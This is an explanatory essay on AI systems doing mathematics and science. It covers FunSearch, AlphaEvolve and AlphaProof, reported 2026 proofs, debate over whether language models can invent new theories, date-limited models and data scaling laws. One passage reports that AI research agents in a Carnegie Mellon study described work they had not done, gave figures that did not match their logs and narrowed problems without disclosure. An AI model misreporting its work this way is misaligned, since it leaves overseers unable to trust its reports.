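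The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The language model rewrote only the function that sets the priorities. FunSearch ran every version, counted the lists in the resulting cap set, and stored the function with that count as its score. It then gave the model two of the better functions and prompted it for an improved one. After about a million attempts, it found a cap set of 512 lists, while the largest previously known had 496.

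The model's parameters stayed the same throughout. Everything the system learned about cap sets was in its collection of programs, which changed the model's next prompt. Each request was for a modest improvement to working code, which is a familiar kind of task, even after the programs had become better than any people had written for the problem.

AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, can rewrite whole programs of several hundred lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* that a person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its collection and puts it in a prompt with other versions and their scores. A fast language model generates many edits, and a slower, stronger one generates fewer but better ones. The system runs each edited program, drops those that fail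 quick tests, and adds the rest to the collection. It keeps some programs because they differ from the others, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices with complex entries using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, four for each of the 16 numbers in the answer. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix can be divided into four 2 by 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

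This method also works on blocks, so the saving grows with the size of the matrices. For matrices 4,096 numbers wide, applying it six times over takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. Other methods use fewer multiplications for 4 by 4 matrices, but they only work if the order of multiplication doesn't matter, which isn't true for blocks.

The language models edited a program that searched for the 48-multiplication method, rather than writing the method themselves. The researchers started AlphaEvolve with a standard optimisation program, which begins with random numbers and adjusts them until they form a valid multiplication method. They scored each version of the program by how few multiplications its methods needed. Over 15 successive edits, AlphaEvolve changed how the program chose its starting numbers, how it adjusted them and what loss it minimised. The improved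 program then found the method, which anyone can verify by multiplying out the formulas.

Novikov and colleagues also tested a version of AlphaEvolve without selective retention, in which every request began from the original program. It did clearly worse, which supports Sutton's emphasis on keeping what works. A version that used only a small language model also did worse, so the quality of the suggestions mattered too. On more than 50 mathematical problems, the full system matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

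### AlphaProof and the proof assistant Lean

Many mathematical questions have no score that rises gradually towards a solution, because a proof is either complete or not. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, checks its proofs with the proof assistant Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that displays what remains to be proved after each step. For example, proving that the sum of two even numbers, 2a and 2b, is even requires finding a whole number c for which 2a + 2b = 2c. If the next step is to choose c = a + b, Lean can confirm the equation and the proof is complete. If the step is to choose c = a − b, the remaining equation is false in general, so the proof can't be completed from there.

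Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe the system in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). Its neural network suggests next steps and estimates how much work remains, and a tree search like AlphaZero's selects which suggestions to explore. Unlike a Go player, who needs only one good move at a time, the system may have to prove several cases after a single step, because a proof step can split a goal into cases that must all be proved.

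To get enough practice problems, the researchers had a language model translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million statements in Lean. Many translations were wrong, but they were still useful for practice because Lean can check proofs of the mistranslated statements too. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and the network trained on the attempts that succeeded. For an especially hard problem, the system also generated many variants and trained on those first, which let it approach the problem gradually, much as AlphaGo Zero approached strong play.

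At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another system solved the geometry problem, and together they reached silver-medal standard. People had translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took two to three days for each solution, far longer than contestants get.

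Later systems could be much simpler. The podcast *An AI Just Solved a 1996 Erdős Problem* (2026) describes a loop in which a strong language model writes a proof, Lean identifies the first step that doesn't follow, and the model tries again. This loop solved several open problems, including one that Erdős and others posed in 1996. General models apparently require less specialised search as they improve.

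### Three proofs from late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and misses by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The hypothesis is that the infinitely many points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some easily described exceptions. If true, this limits how large the formula's errors can become, however far one counts.

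In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the known minimum share of these points on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted by TechSpot, saw no way for such approaches to prove the hypothesis itself. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude using a different approach. The proof also establishes the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

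The new proof started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method builds a polynomial with a zero at every point he wants to count, and each zero is repeated many times, as the zero of x² at 0 is repeated twice. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so this limits the number of points. But checking for repeated zeros takes calculus, which has no equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof replaces the repeated zeros with a long chain of "theta lifts", transformations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

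Reports differ on who found this replacement. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with working out how long it had to be, while Freedom Bunker credits Claude with the whole step. Both report that Alpöge chose the direction and that Claude outpaced him near the end. The work took about six weeks. Alpöge acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

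The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the community ran several independent checking programs, two of which have been proved never to accept a false proof. They also had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement it is given. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version that Alpöge posted five days after the first.

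OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture relied less on human guidance. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. Waves can briefly combine into a very high peak, and the conjecture implies that they are far less concentrated at a typical moment than at the moment they peak. Quanta Magazine's *A Tower of Conjectures That Rests Upon a Needle* (2023) places it at the top of a hierarchy in which each conjecture implies the one below. At the bottom is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets containing needles that point in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture states that its dimension, another measure of size, is always as large as possible.

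OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, and therefore the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. Mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three in 2025. In Quanta Magazine's *'Once in a Century' Proof Settles Math's Kakeya Conjecture* (2025), a colleague called the 2025 proof "a once-in-a-century kind of result". According to OpenAI's account in ITHome's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), the key to the model's proof is a new auxiliary equation that it constructs. The model produced the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. People had supplied the conjecture and the earlier theory, and OpenAI asked outside experts how to publish the result, but OpenAI attributes the argument itself to the model.

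Google DeepMind's result of December 2026 concerns number systems in which some numbers can be factored in more than one way. If √−5 counts as a whole number, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in such a system, and the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts how often each possible class group occurs. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, a team of AI agents proved one case of the conjecture under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems. The rest of the conjecture remains open.

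### Whether the models only recombine

All three proofs are new results. But the systems had time to reason and ways to check their work, so the proofs don't refute Chollet's view of what a trained network can do on its own.

Some details support Howard's milder view, that models interpolate within an enormous distribution. Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were both known long before 2026. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen identifies the crux of another OpenAI proof as a particular use of an Uhlmann transformation, a familiar tool of quantum theory. The proof introduces this use deep in the text as if it were obvious. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* complains that a passage in an OpenAI proof closely resembles a 2016 paper that the proof doesn't cite, and says the 2016 paper was surely in the training data.

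Human mathematicians also work from known methods. If combining theta lifts with Stepanov's argument counts as interpolation, then interpolation has solved the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, told AFP that he doubted any human had come close to finding this proof (NTV, *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu*, 2026). Even if models only recombine known methods, it no longer follows that hard open problems are out of their reach.

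Another result from October is OpenAI's system disproving the exponential time hypothesis, as UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes. The hypothesis is, roughly, that the time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Most experts believed it, and hundreds of papers assumed it. The system disproved it by giving a faster algorithm, and the proof has been written in Lean. This is hard to explain as a blend of the existing literature, because a model that reproduced the prevailing opinion would have supported the hypothesis.

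Checking alone doesn't explain these proofs either. Lean rejects invalid steps, but most valid steps don't bring a proof closer to completion. If a proof needs 100 steps, and only one in ten of the valid options at each step is useful, a blind search would have to try about 10^100 sequences. A model that succeeds must be choosing useful steps far more often than chance, on problems for which its training data contained no solution. This is the best evidence in these results that what the models learned carries over to unfamiliar problems.

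Their success rate is harder to determine because companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely say how many they tried. Computing can also be expensive. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Choosing the problem is also part of the work. After OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, users got two other models to prove one of the ten results in an ordinary chat. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the main obstacle is often that nobody has asked the right question. But those users had the advantage of already knowing that a model could solve the problem.

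### Research without a reliable checker

Lean can't test whether a proof explains anything or whether a theorem was worth proving. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about when certain formulas can be reversed. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem, told Fortune (2026) that people could check that the counterexample was correct, but that it would be nice "to be able to tell a story". In most research, whether a result is correct is also in doubt, and models make serious mistakes when they evaluate their own work.

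Some of these mistakes are about novelty. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's findings from an exercise in which teams of scientists worked with its model Claude Mythos 5.2. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. A system with this flaw could keep the wrong ideas even if it had produced better ones.

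Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, with powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. According to Inc. Russia, none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems. About 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, most often because they described work that the system had not done. Some gave figures that did not match the system's logs, and in 21 cases the system had narrowed the problem without disclosing it. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, a model that also ranked first among the contestants. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact counts are uncertain.

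More time did not make up for poor checking. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours per problem and still did badly, while GPT-6 Astra's median was 1.3 hours. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also concludes that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a test of whether models can do innovative AI research.

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own everyday work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) held the models to the standards they apply to people. The models had to gather the context themselves and use the necessary tools. In October, the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

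A second round in November tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmarks mostly use questions with easily graded answers, so they can miss differences in judgement.

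On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Asking for more drafts might produce more varied ideas, but someone would still have to choose among them, and the models would be poor judges because they preferred their own output to better human work.

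## Can a model reach ideas that came after its training data?

The proofs of late 2026 answered questions that mathematicians had already posed, and Lean could confirm the answers. Someone who proposes a new theory of nature usually has neither advantage. Demis Hassabis has suggested a way to test whether an AI system could do so without them. He asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

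This Einstein test requires a date-limited model with no text from after the cutoff in its training data. Today's chatbots can't take it because their training data contain many explanations of general relativity.

### The Einstein test and the transistor prediction

A 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, *The Extrapolation Problem*, proposed a similar test. It predicted that language models like GPT-3 would never be able to extrapolate, but said this would be proved wrong if a model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier produced schematics for a transistor. The transistor dates from 1947, but the Schrödinger equation and a proposal for one type of transistor had both appeared in 1926. The post therefore treated logic and mathematics as the only missing pieces, and allowed the developers to supply the correct values of physical constants.

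One commenter replied that a large enough network could learn to extrapolate by picking up from pretraining which patterns are common in the world. Another, who teaches machine learning, objected that the theorems about what networks can approximate cover only a bounded range of inputs, so they guarantee interpolation at best. Both may be right, because the theorems don't rule out extrapolation.

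Both tests have a problem with dates. Julius Lilienfeld, who made the 1926 proposal, received a US patent on it in January 1930, so a model trained on that year's patents might pass by retrieving his design. Einstein had taken the most important step towards general relativity well before 1911. In a 1907 review article, he proposed what became the equivalence principle, which says that a person in a closed box can't tell whether the box is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. Much of the remaining work was finding mathematics that fitted this and a few other principles. A cutoff in 1906 would make the test harder, because the model would have Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity but not the equivalence principle.

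### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that current language models would fail the Einstein test. He presented it as a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML.

He starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. If you know that rain makes the street wet and that it is raining, you can deduce that the street is wet. If you have seen the street get wet on many rainy days, you can infer the rule by induction. If you wake up to a wet street and conclude that it rained, that is abduction, an inference to something that would explain what you see. That conclusion can be wrong, since a water main may have burst.

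In a 1952 letter, Einstein described discovery as a jump from experience to a theory's basic assumptions, followed by deducing testable consequences. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, but he thinks it can't make the jump that produces those assumptions.

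According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can perform ordinary abduction, as when a doctor picks the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms. He thinks they lack "manipulative abduction", which invents a cause that nobody has yet put into words. His two main premises are that Einstein had no significant error to correct and that Einstein's jump came from imagined bodily experience.

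### A new theory without an error to correct

With a squared-error loss, training adjustments shrink in proportion to a model's error and stop when the error reaches zero. Zahavy argues that a model trained on the measurements available to Einstein would have been close to zero error. For example, Newton's theory assumes that a body's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it, and the physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in a billion.

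The one known exception was Mercury, whose orbit turned about 43 arcseconds (an eightieth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers suspected a hidden planet, which they called Vulcan. Zahavy expects that a system driven by prediction error would also have added a planet instead of rethinking space and time. The Vulcan hypothesis is ordinary abduction, since it explains a surprising observation without changing any law.

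This is a good argument against a system that only fits measurements. Newton's theory and general relativity predict almost the same values for nearly everything physicists had measured by 1907, so the data gave little reason to prefer one over the other. The theories are like the two rules that agree between −1 and 1 and differ everywhere else.

A conflict between theories can prompt a search for a new theory, just as prediction errors can. By Zahavy's own account, such a conflict drove Einstein. Newton's gravity acts directly between distant bodies, while electric and magnetic forces act through fields. Zahavy accepts that an AI system might find such a conflict in the scientific literature, much as it finds a bug in code, but he adds that finding a conflict doesn't show how to resolve it. A failed proof doesn't show how to correct it either, yet AlphaProof can find a correct proof by trying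 alternatives. The greater difficulty for physics is that it has no equivalent of Lean to confirm a proposed axiom.

Einstein did have partial checks. His equations had to agree with Newton's when gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations by 1913 but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations failed this check. The theory they published instead gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. In November 1915, Einstein found that his revised equations gave the correct orbit.

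A program that searched through candidate theories could use both checks. Zahavy objects that a preference for simple theories would mislead such a search, because Einstein tried and abandoned equations more complicated than Newton's on the way to his own theory. A search can allow for this by keeping some candidates that look worse at first, as AlphaEvolve does with programs that differ from the rest. Nobody has shown that this would work for theories of physics.

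### Whether the jump requires a body

Zahavy thinks a language model can't do thought experiments like Einstein's, because it has only words and no experience of what they refer to. Einstein recalled realising that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist inside an accelerating box, who sees every released object fall at the same rate. Because this would feel exactly like standing in a gravitational field, he concluded that acceleration and gravity were equivalent.

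Zahavy's remedy is to give AI systems world models, programs that simulate an environment. Google's video generator Veo can show an apple falling, but he thinks this is only because unsupported objects usually fall in its training data. Genie, another Google system, also lets a user act inside the simulated world. Zahavy thinks the ability to act is necessary for thought experiments such as cutting the cable of a lift.

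*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an objection by Zheng-Xin that general relativity can be reached by other routes, such as a later reconstruction by the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman assumed that a particle carries gravity, as the photon carries light, and arrived at Einstein's equations largely by deduction, without Einstein's thought experiment about a falling observer. But this route wouldn't help a model trained on text up to 1911, because it relies on quantum field theory, which physicists developed later.

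Balani and Panda themselves offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900, with no bodily experience to suggest it, Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a constant. In their account, he was responding to a contradiction within classical physics, which implied that a hot object emits infinite energy at high frequencies. Planck's assumption removes the problem because a high-frequency unit is so large that the object's heat can rarely supply one.

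Historians of physics generally describe Planck's motive differently. They say he needed a theory to justify a formula he had just found, which fitted new measurements of this radiation. Either way, the case is evidence against the claim that every such jump needs a body. It is weaker evidence that new theories arise without an error to correct, because the measurements had shown that an earlier formula was wrong.

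Balani and Panda conclude that language models lack something else, a physical penalty for being wrong. A model uses no more energy to give a false answer than a true one, so nothing forces it to abandon a bad rule. They cite tests in which a 70-billion-parameter model got 100% of familiar physics tasks right but only 17% of unfamiliar ones, while the spread of its word probabilities barely changed. This suggests the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. The tests don't show that the remedy has to involve energy, since training could also reward a model for noticing and resolving contradictions. Balani and Panda have not tested their proposal.

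Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that diagrams and notation can serve some of the functions that Zahavy assigns to the body. For instance, a mathematician can trace two paths of arrows in a commutative diagram to check that two sequences of operations give the same result. Farmer focuses mainly on discoveries that two separately developed structures are the same. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may be one of these discoveries, because it identifies resistance to acceleration with gravitational mass.

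Farmer's evidence is a single episode. Given a figure about the lasting effects of gravitational waves, a model proposed that the mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. Farmer says one case can refute a universal "cannot" but can't establish a general ability. He also proposes a benchmark with disguised sources and decoys, but reports no results from it.

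These replies cast doubt on the claim that every scientific jump needs a body, but they don't show that a language model could have made Einstein's jump. Text describes what falling and accelerating feel like, so a model has some indirect access to the experience. Experiments could test whether that is enough, but Zahavy's paper doesn't include any.

The successes described so far don't settle the question either. Zahavy limits his claim about bodily experience to the physical sciences, so the 2026 proofs don't refute it. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that none of Peirce's three kinds of inference alone explains where new rules in mathematics come from. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) reports that Zahavy's limit is still under debate, because laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from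 hypotheses that the AI system Co-Scientist generated. But a hypothesis can be new and correct without requiring a new concept, so Zahavy could count these hypotheses as ordinary abduction.

### Tests of abduction in current models

Researchers have no agreed definition of the jump to new ideas, which is part of the difficulty. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) divide it into four steps, asking what a model's default way of completing some data is, whether the model can abandon that default when it breaks a stated constraint, whether the new structure agrees with later observations, and how successive jumps build on each other. They test the first two on small mathematical problems.

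In the simplest problem, a process has one starting state and one end state, and the model has to describe a hidden stage in between. By default, the hidden stage also has one state. The constraints then require an operation that moves at least one hidden state, returns every state to its place when applied a second time, and doesn't move the hidden state reached from the start. The operation must therefore swap at least two other states, so there are at least three hidden states. Because the constraints allow at most three, the answer is unique apart from the names of the states.

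Shi and colleagues tested 14 models on 259 problems from three families. On the main set, three commercial models gave a default answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, and the correct unusual answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Guessing can't explain this, because random answers to some of the problems would be right less than once in a billion tries. Across all runs, the models gave a default answer in only one of 13,300 constrained trials.

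These results show that models aren't stuck with the first structure that fits the data. But the researchers supplied both the constraints and the form of the answer, so a model could find the solution by deduction, as in the example above. Einstein had to choose his own constraints, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing them is part of the broader question. They leave the third and fourth steps for future work.

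Models do less well when they have to generate the explanation themselves. Balani and Panda describe a benchmark by Sun and Saparov on which models find good, economical hypotheses for simple artificial worlds but do much worse as the worlds become more complex.

A model might also appear to make a jump because it remembers one from the history of science. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small test of this with an open model of 20 billion parameters. The model had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. In the first condition, the text used real names. In the other two, the researchers replaced the names with meaningless labels, and in one of these they also removed the figures on how well each explanation fitted the data. They ran each episode 12 times per condition, and guessing would be right half the time.

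| Rival explanations | Named | Disguised, with figures | Disguised, without figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two episodes made up by the researchers | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five episodes | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that, on these episodes, the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer instead of judging the explanations. Relativity fits this conclusion because its characteristic formula is recognisable even when the symbols are renamed.

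Memory explains the results on the made-up episodes less well. The model can't have remembered how they turned out, yet its accuracy on them fell from 83% to 25% when the names were removed. Meaningful words seem to help a model reason about a problem as well as recognise it, and renaming also affects performance on school arithmetic, according to the study. So memory probably accounts for less of the model's success than the drop from 87% to 48% suggests. The test is also very small, and the model is far weaker than the best models of 2026.

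### What date-limited models have done so far

A date-limited model doesn't need disguises, because its training data should contain nothing about later discoveries. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a model of the same design on modern web pages.

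They first measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were to talkie, meaning how low a probability the model gave their words. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A rise is expected in a model trained only on earlier text, but surprise is a weak measure of foresight because a description's vocabulary may also raise it. When asked directly, talkie called a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

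Python gives a clearer test of generalisation, because nobody wrote programs for digital computers before 1931. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example functions in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test. These models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct solution was either a single simple line, such as one adding two inputs, or a small change to an example.

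In the best of these solutions, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. The model had to write the function that decodes it, and did so by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. The solution is new and written in an unfamiliar language, but it is very close to an example in the prompt and required no new concept.

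GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1900, bears more directly on the Einstein test. Some of its answers hint that light comes in separate units of energy, an idea Einstein proposed in 1905. Its developer has doubts about how much this means, and the modern language models used in its training may have introduced some later knowledge. Text from before 1900 also includes Newton's theory that light consists of particles and later writing about energy, which a model could combine.

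Hindsight makes such hints look better than they are. If a model gives hundreds of vague answers about light, a reader who knows modern physics can pick out the one that resembles Einstein's idea, but a reader in 1900 could not have known which one to pursue. An answer would count as a discovery only if it came with a reason to prefer it over the others, such as a calculation that matches a known experiment.

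De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, tested whether a model could reach an older discovery, that the Earth moves around the Sun. He trained a model of 110 million parameters on general books, with modern astronomy filtered out, and then on astronomical works from before Copernicus. After the astronomical training, the model mentioned a moving Earth in 5.7% of its outputs, down from 8.3% before it, and nearly all its writing was only partly coherent. None of the statements about a moving Earth amounts to a theory, and some may come from passages that the filter missed, since the general books included fairly recent ones.

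### Why small size and leaks make the results hard to interpret

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared several date-limited models with modern ones. They trained one of the date-limited models, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. The last column shows the models' scores on difficult school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

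| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

Some of the questions may assume knowledge from after a model's cutoff, but the scores are low enough to make a failure on the Einstein test uninformative. A model that can barely answer school science questions would probably fail to derive general relativity even if language models in general could. Modern models of the same size would probably fail too if they hadn't read the answer.

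Poor scans add to the problem. Texts from 1930 were published only in print, so a computer has to transcribe them from images of the pages, and it often makes mistakes. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which defeats the purpose of training only on old texts.

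Leaks create the opposite risk, that a model looks more inventive than it is. An old book may have a modern introduction or footnote, or a library may have misdated a document. Despite a filter for anachronisms, an earlier version of talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. A sentence about curved spacetime could get through in the same way, and one might be enough to spoil the Einstein test.

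Teaching a date-limited model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to grade talkie's answers and another to generate practice conversations with it. After this kind of training, an earlier version answered in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, building every training answer for TypewriterLM from words in a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of common words such as "the". But they still used a Claude model to write 1,000 of the questions, which human reviewers checked for modern knowledge. They also say that removing every leak from scanned archives remains difficult.

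Larger models would make failures more informative. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but as of early December no model with such an early cutoff appears to be larger than talkie. The group estimates it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. An Einstein test for a system as capable as today's best would therefore need something besides old books, perhaps reinforcement learning on math problems that reveal no later physics.

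## How much data general knowledge needs, and whether returns diminish

Date-limited models are small partly because there is so little usable text from before 1931. Developers of modern models have far more, but some people expect them to reach a similar limit. They argue that a model handles a case well only if its training data contained enough similar cases. General knowledge consists largely of rare cases, such as minor poets, uncommon diseases and the by-laws of small towns. The rarer a case is, the more text a developer has to collect to find enough examples, so each gain takes more text than the last. They conclude that the gains must eventually stop, because people have written only a finite amount.

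A made-up example shows how quickly the returns from more data could diminish. Suppose there are a billion facts, and people mention the second most common fact half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on, which is roughly how word frequencies behave in ordinary text. Suppose also that people ask about each fact as often as they mention it, and that a model learns a fact once it has seen it a fixed number of times. A model that knows the 1,000 most common facts can then answer 35% of questions. Each tenfold increase in data adds about 11 percentage points, so the model can answer 46% with ten times as much data and 57% with a hundred times as much.

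The model in this example learns every fact separately, learns only from human text, and must answer from memory. Real systems can partly avoid each restriction, but how much this helps depends on the kind of knowledge.

### The scaling law for data

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or computing power. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one to the results of more than 400 language models:

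L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token on text outside the training data, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every word of a text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

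The researchers also built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of this size trained on this much data, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Doubling the data divides the last term, which depends on the amount of data, by 2^0.28. This cuts it by about 18%, from 0.163 to 0.134. A second doubling brings it down to 0.111. The first 1.4 trillion additional tokens lower the loss by 0.029, and the next 2.8 trillion by only 0.024. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28) times as much data, or about 12 times.

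These figures depend heavily on the exponent. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed much of the original data from a chart and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. Their fit gave β = 0.37. With that value, doubling the data cuts the data term by about 22%, and halving the term takes six to seven times as much data. The exponent matters more for larger cuts. A 90% cut takes about 3,700 times as much data with the original exponent but about 540 times with the new one.

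Returns diminish in both versions, but what diminishes is the fall in loss. The formula contains no term for what a model can do.

### Why a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are a poor test of a model's abilities. Many are easy to predict, such as the "of" after "as a matter", and others are nearly unpredictable, such as the name of a character in a new story. Suppose only one token in 1,000 depends on following a difficult argument. If a model raises the probability it gives to the right token in those places from 1% to 90%, it goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045.

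Small improvements also compound over long tasks. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake from 37% to 90%.

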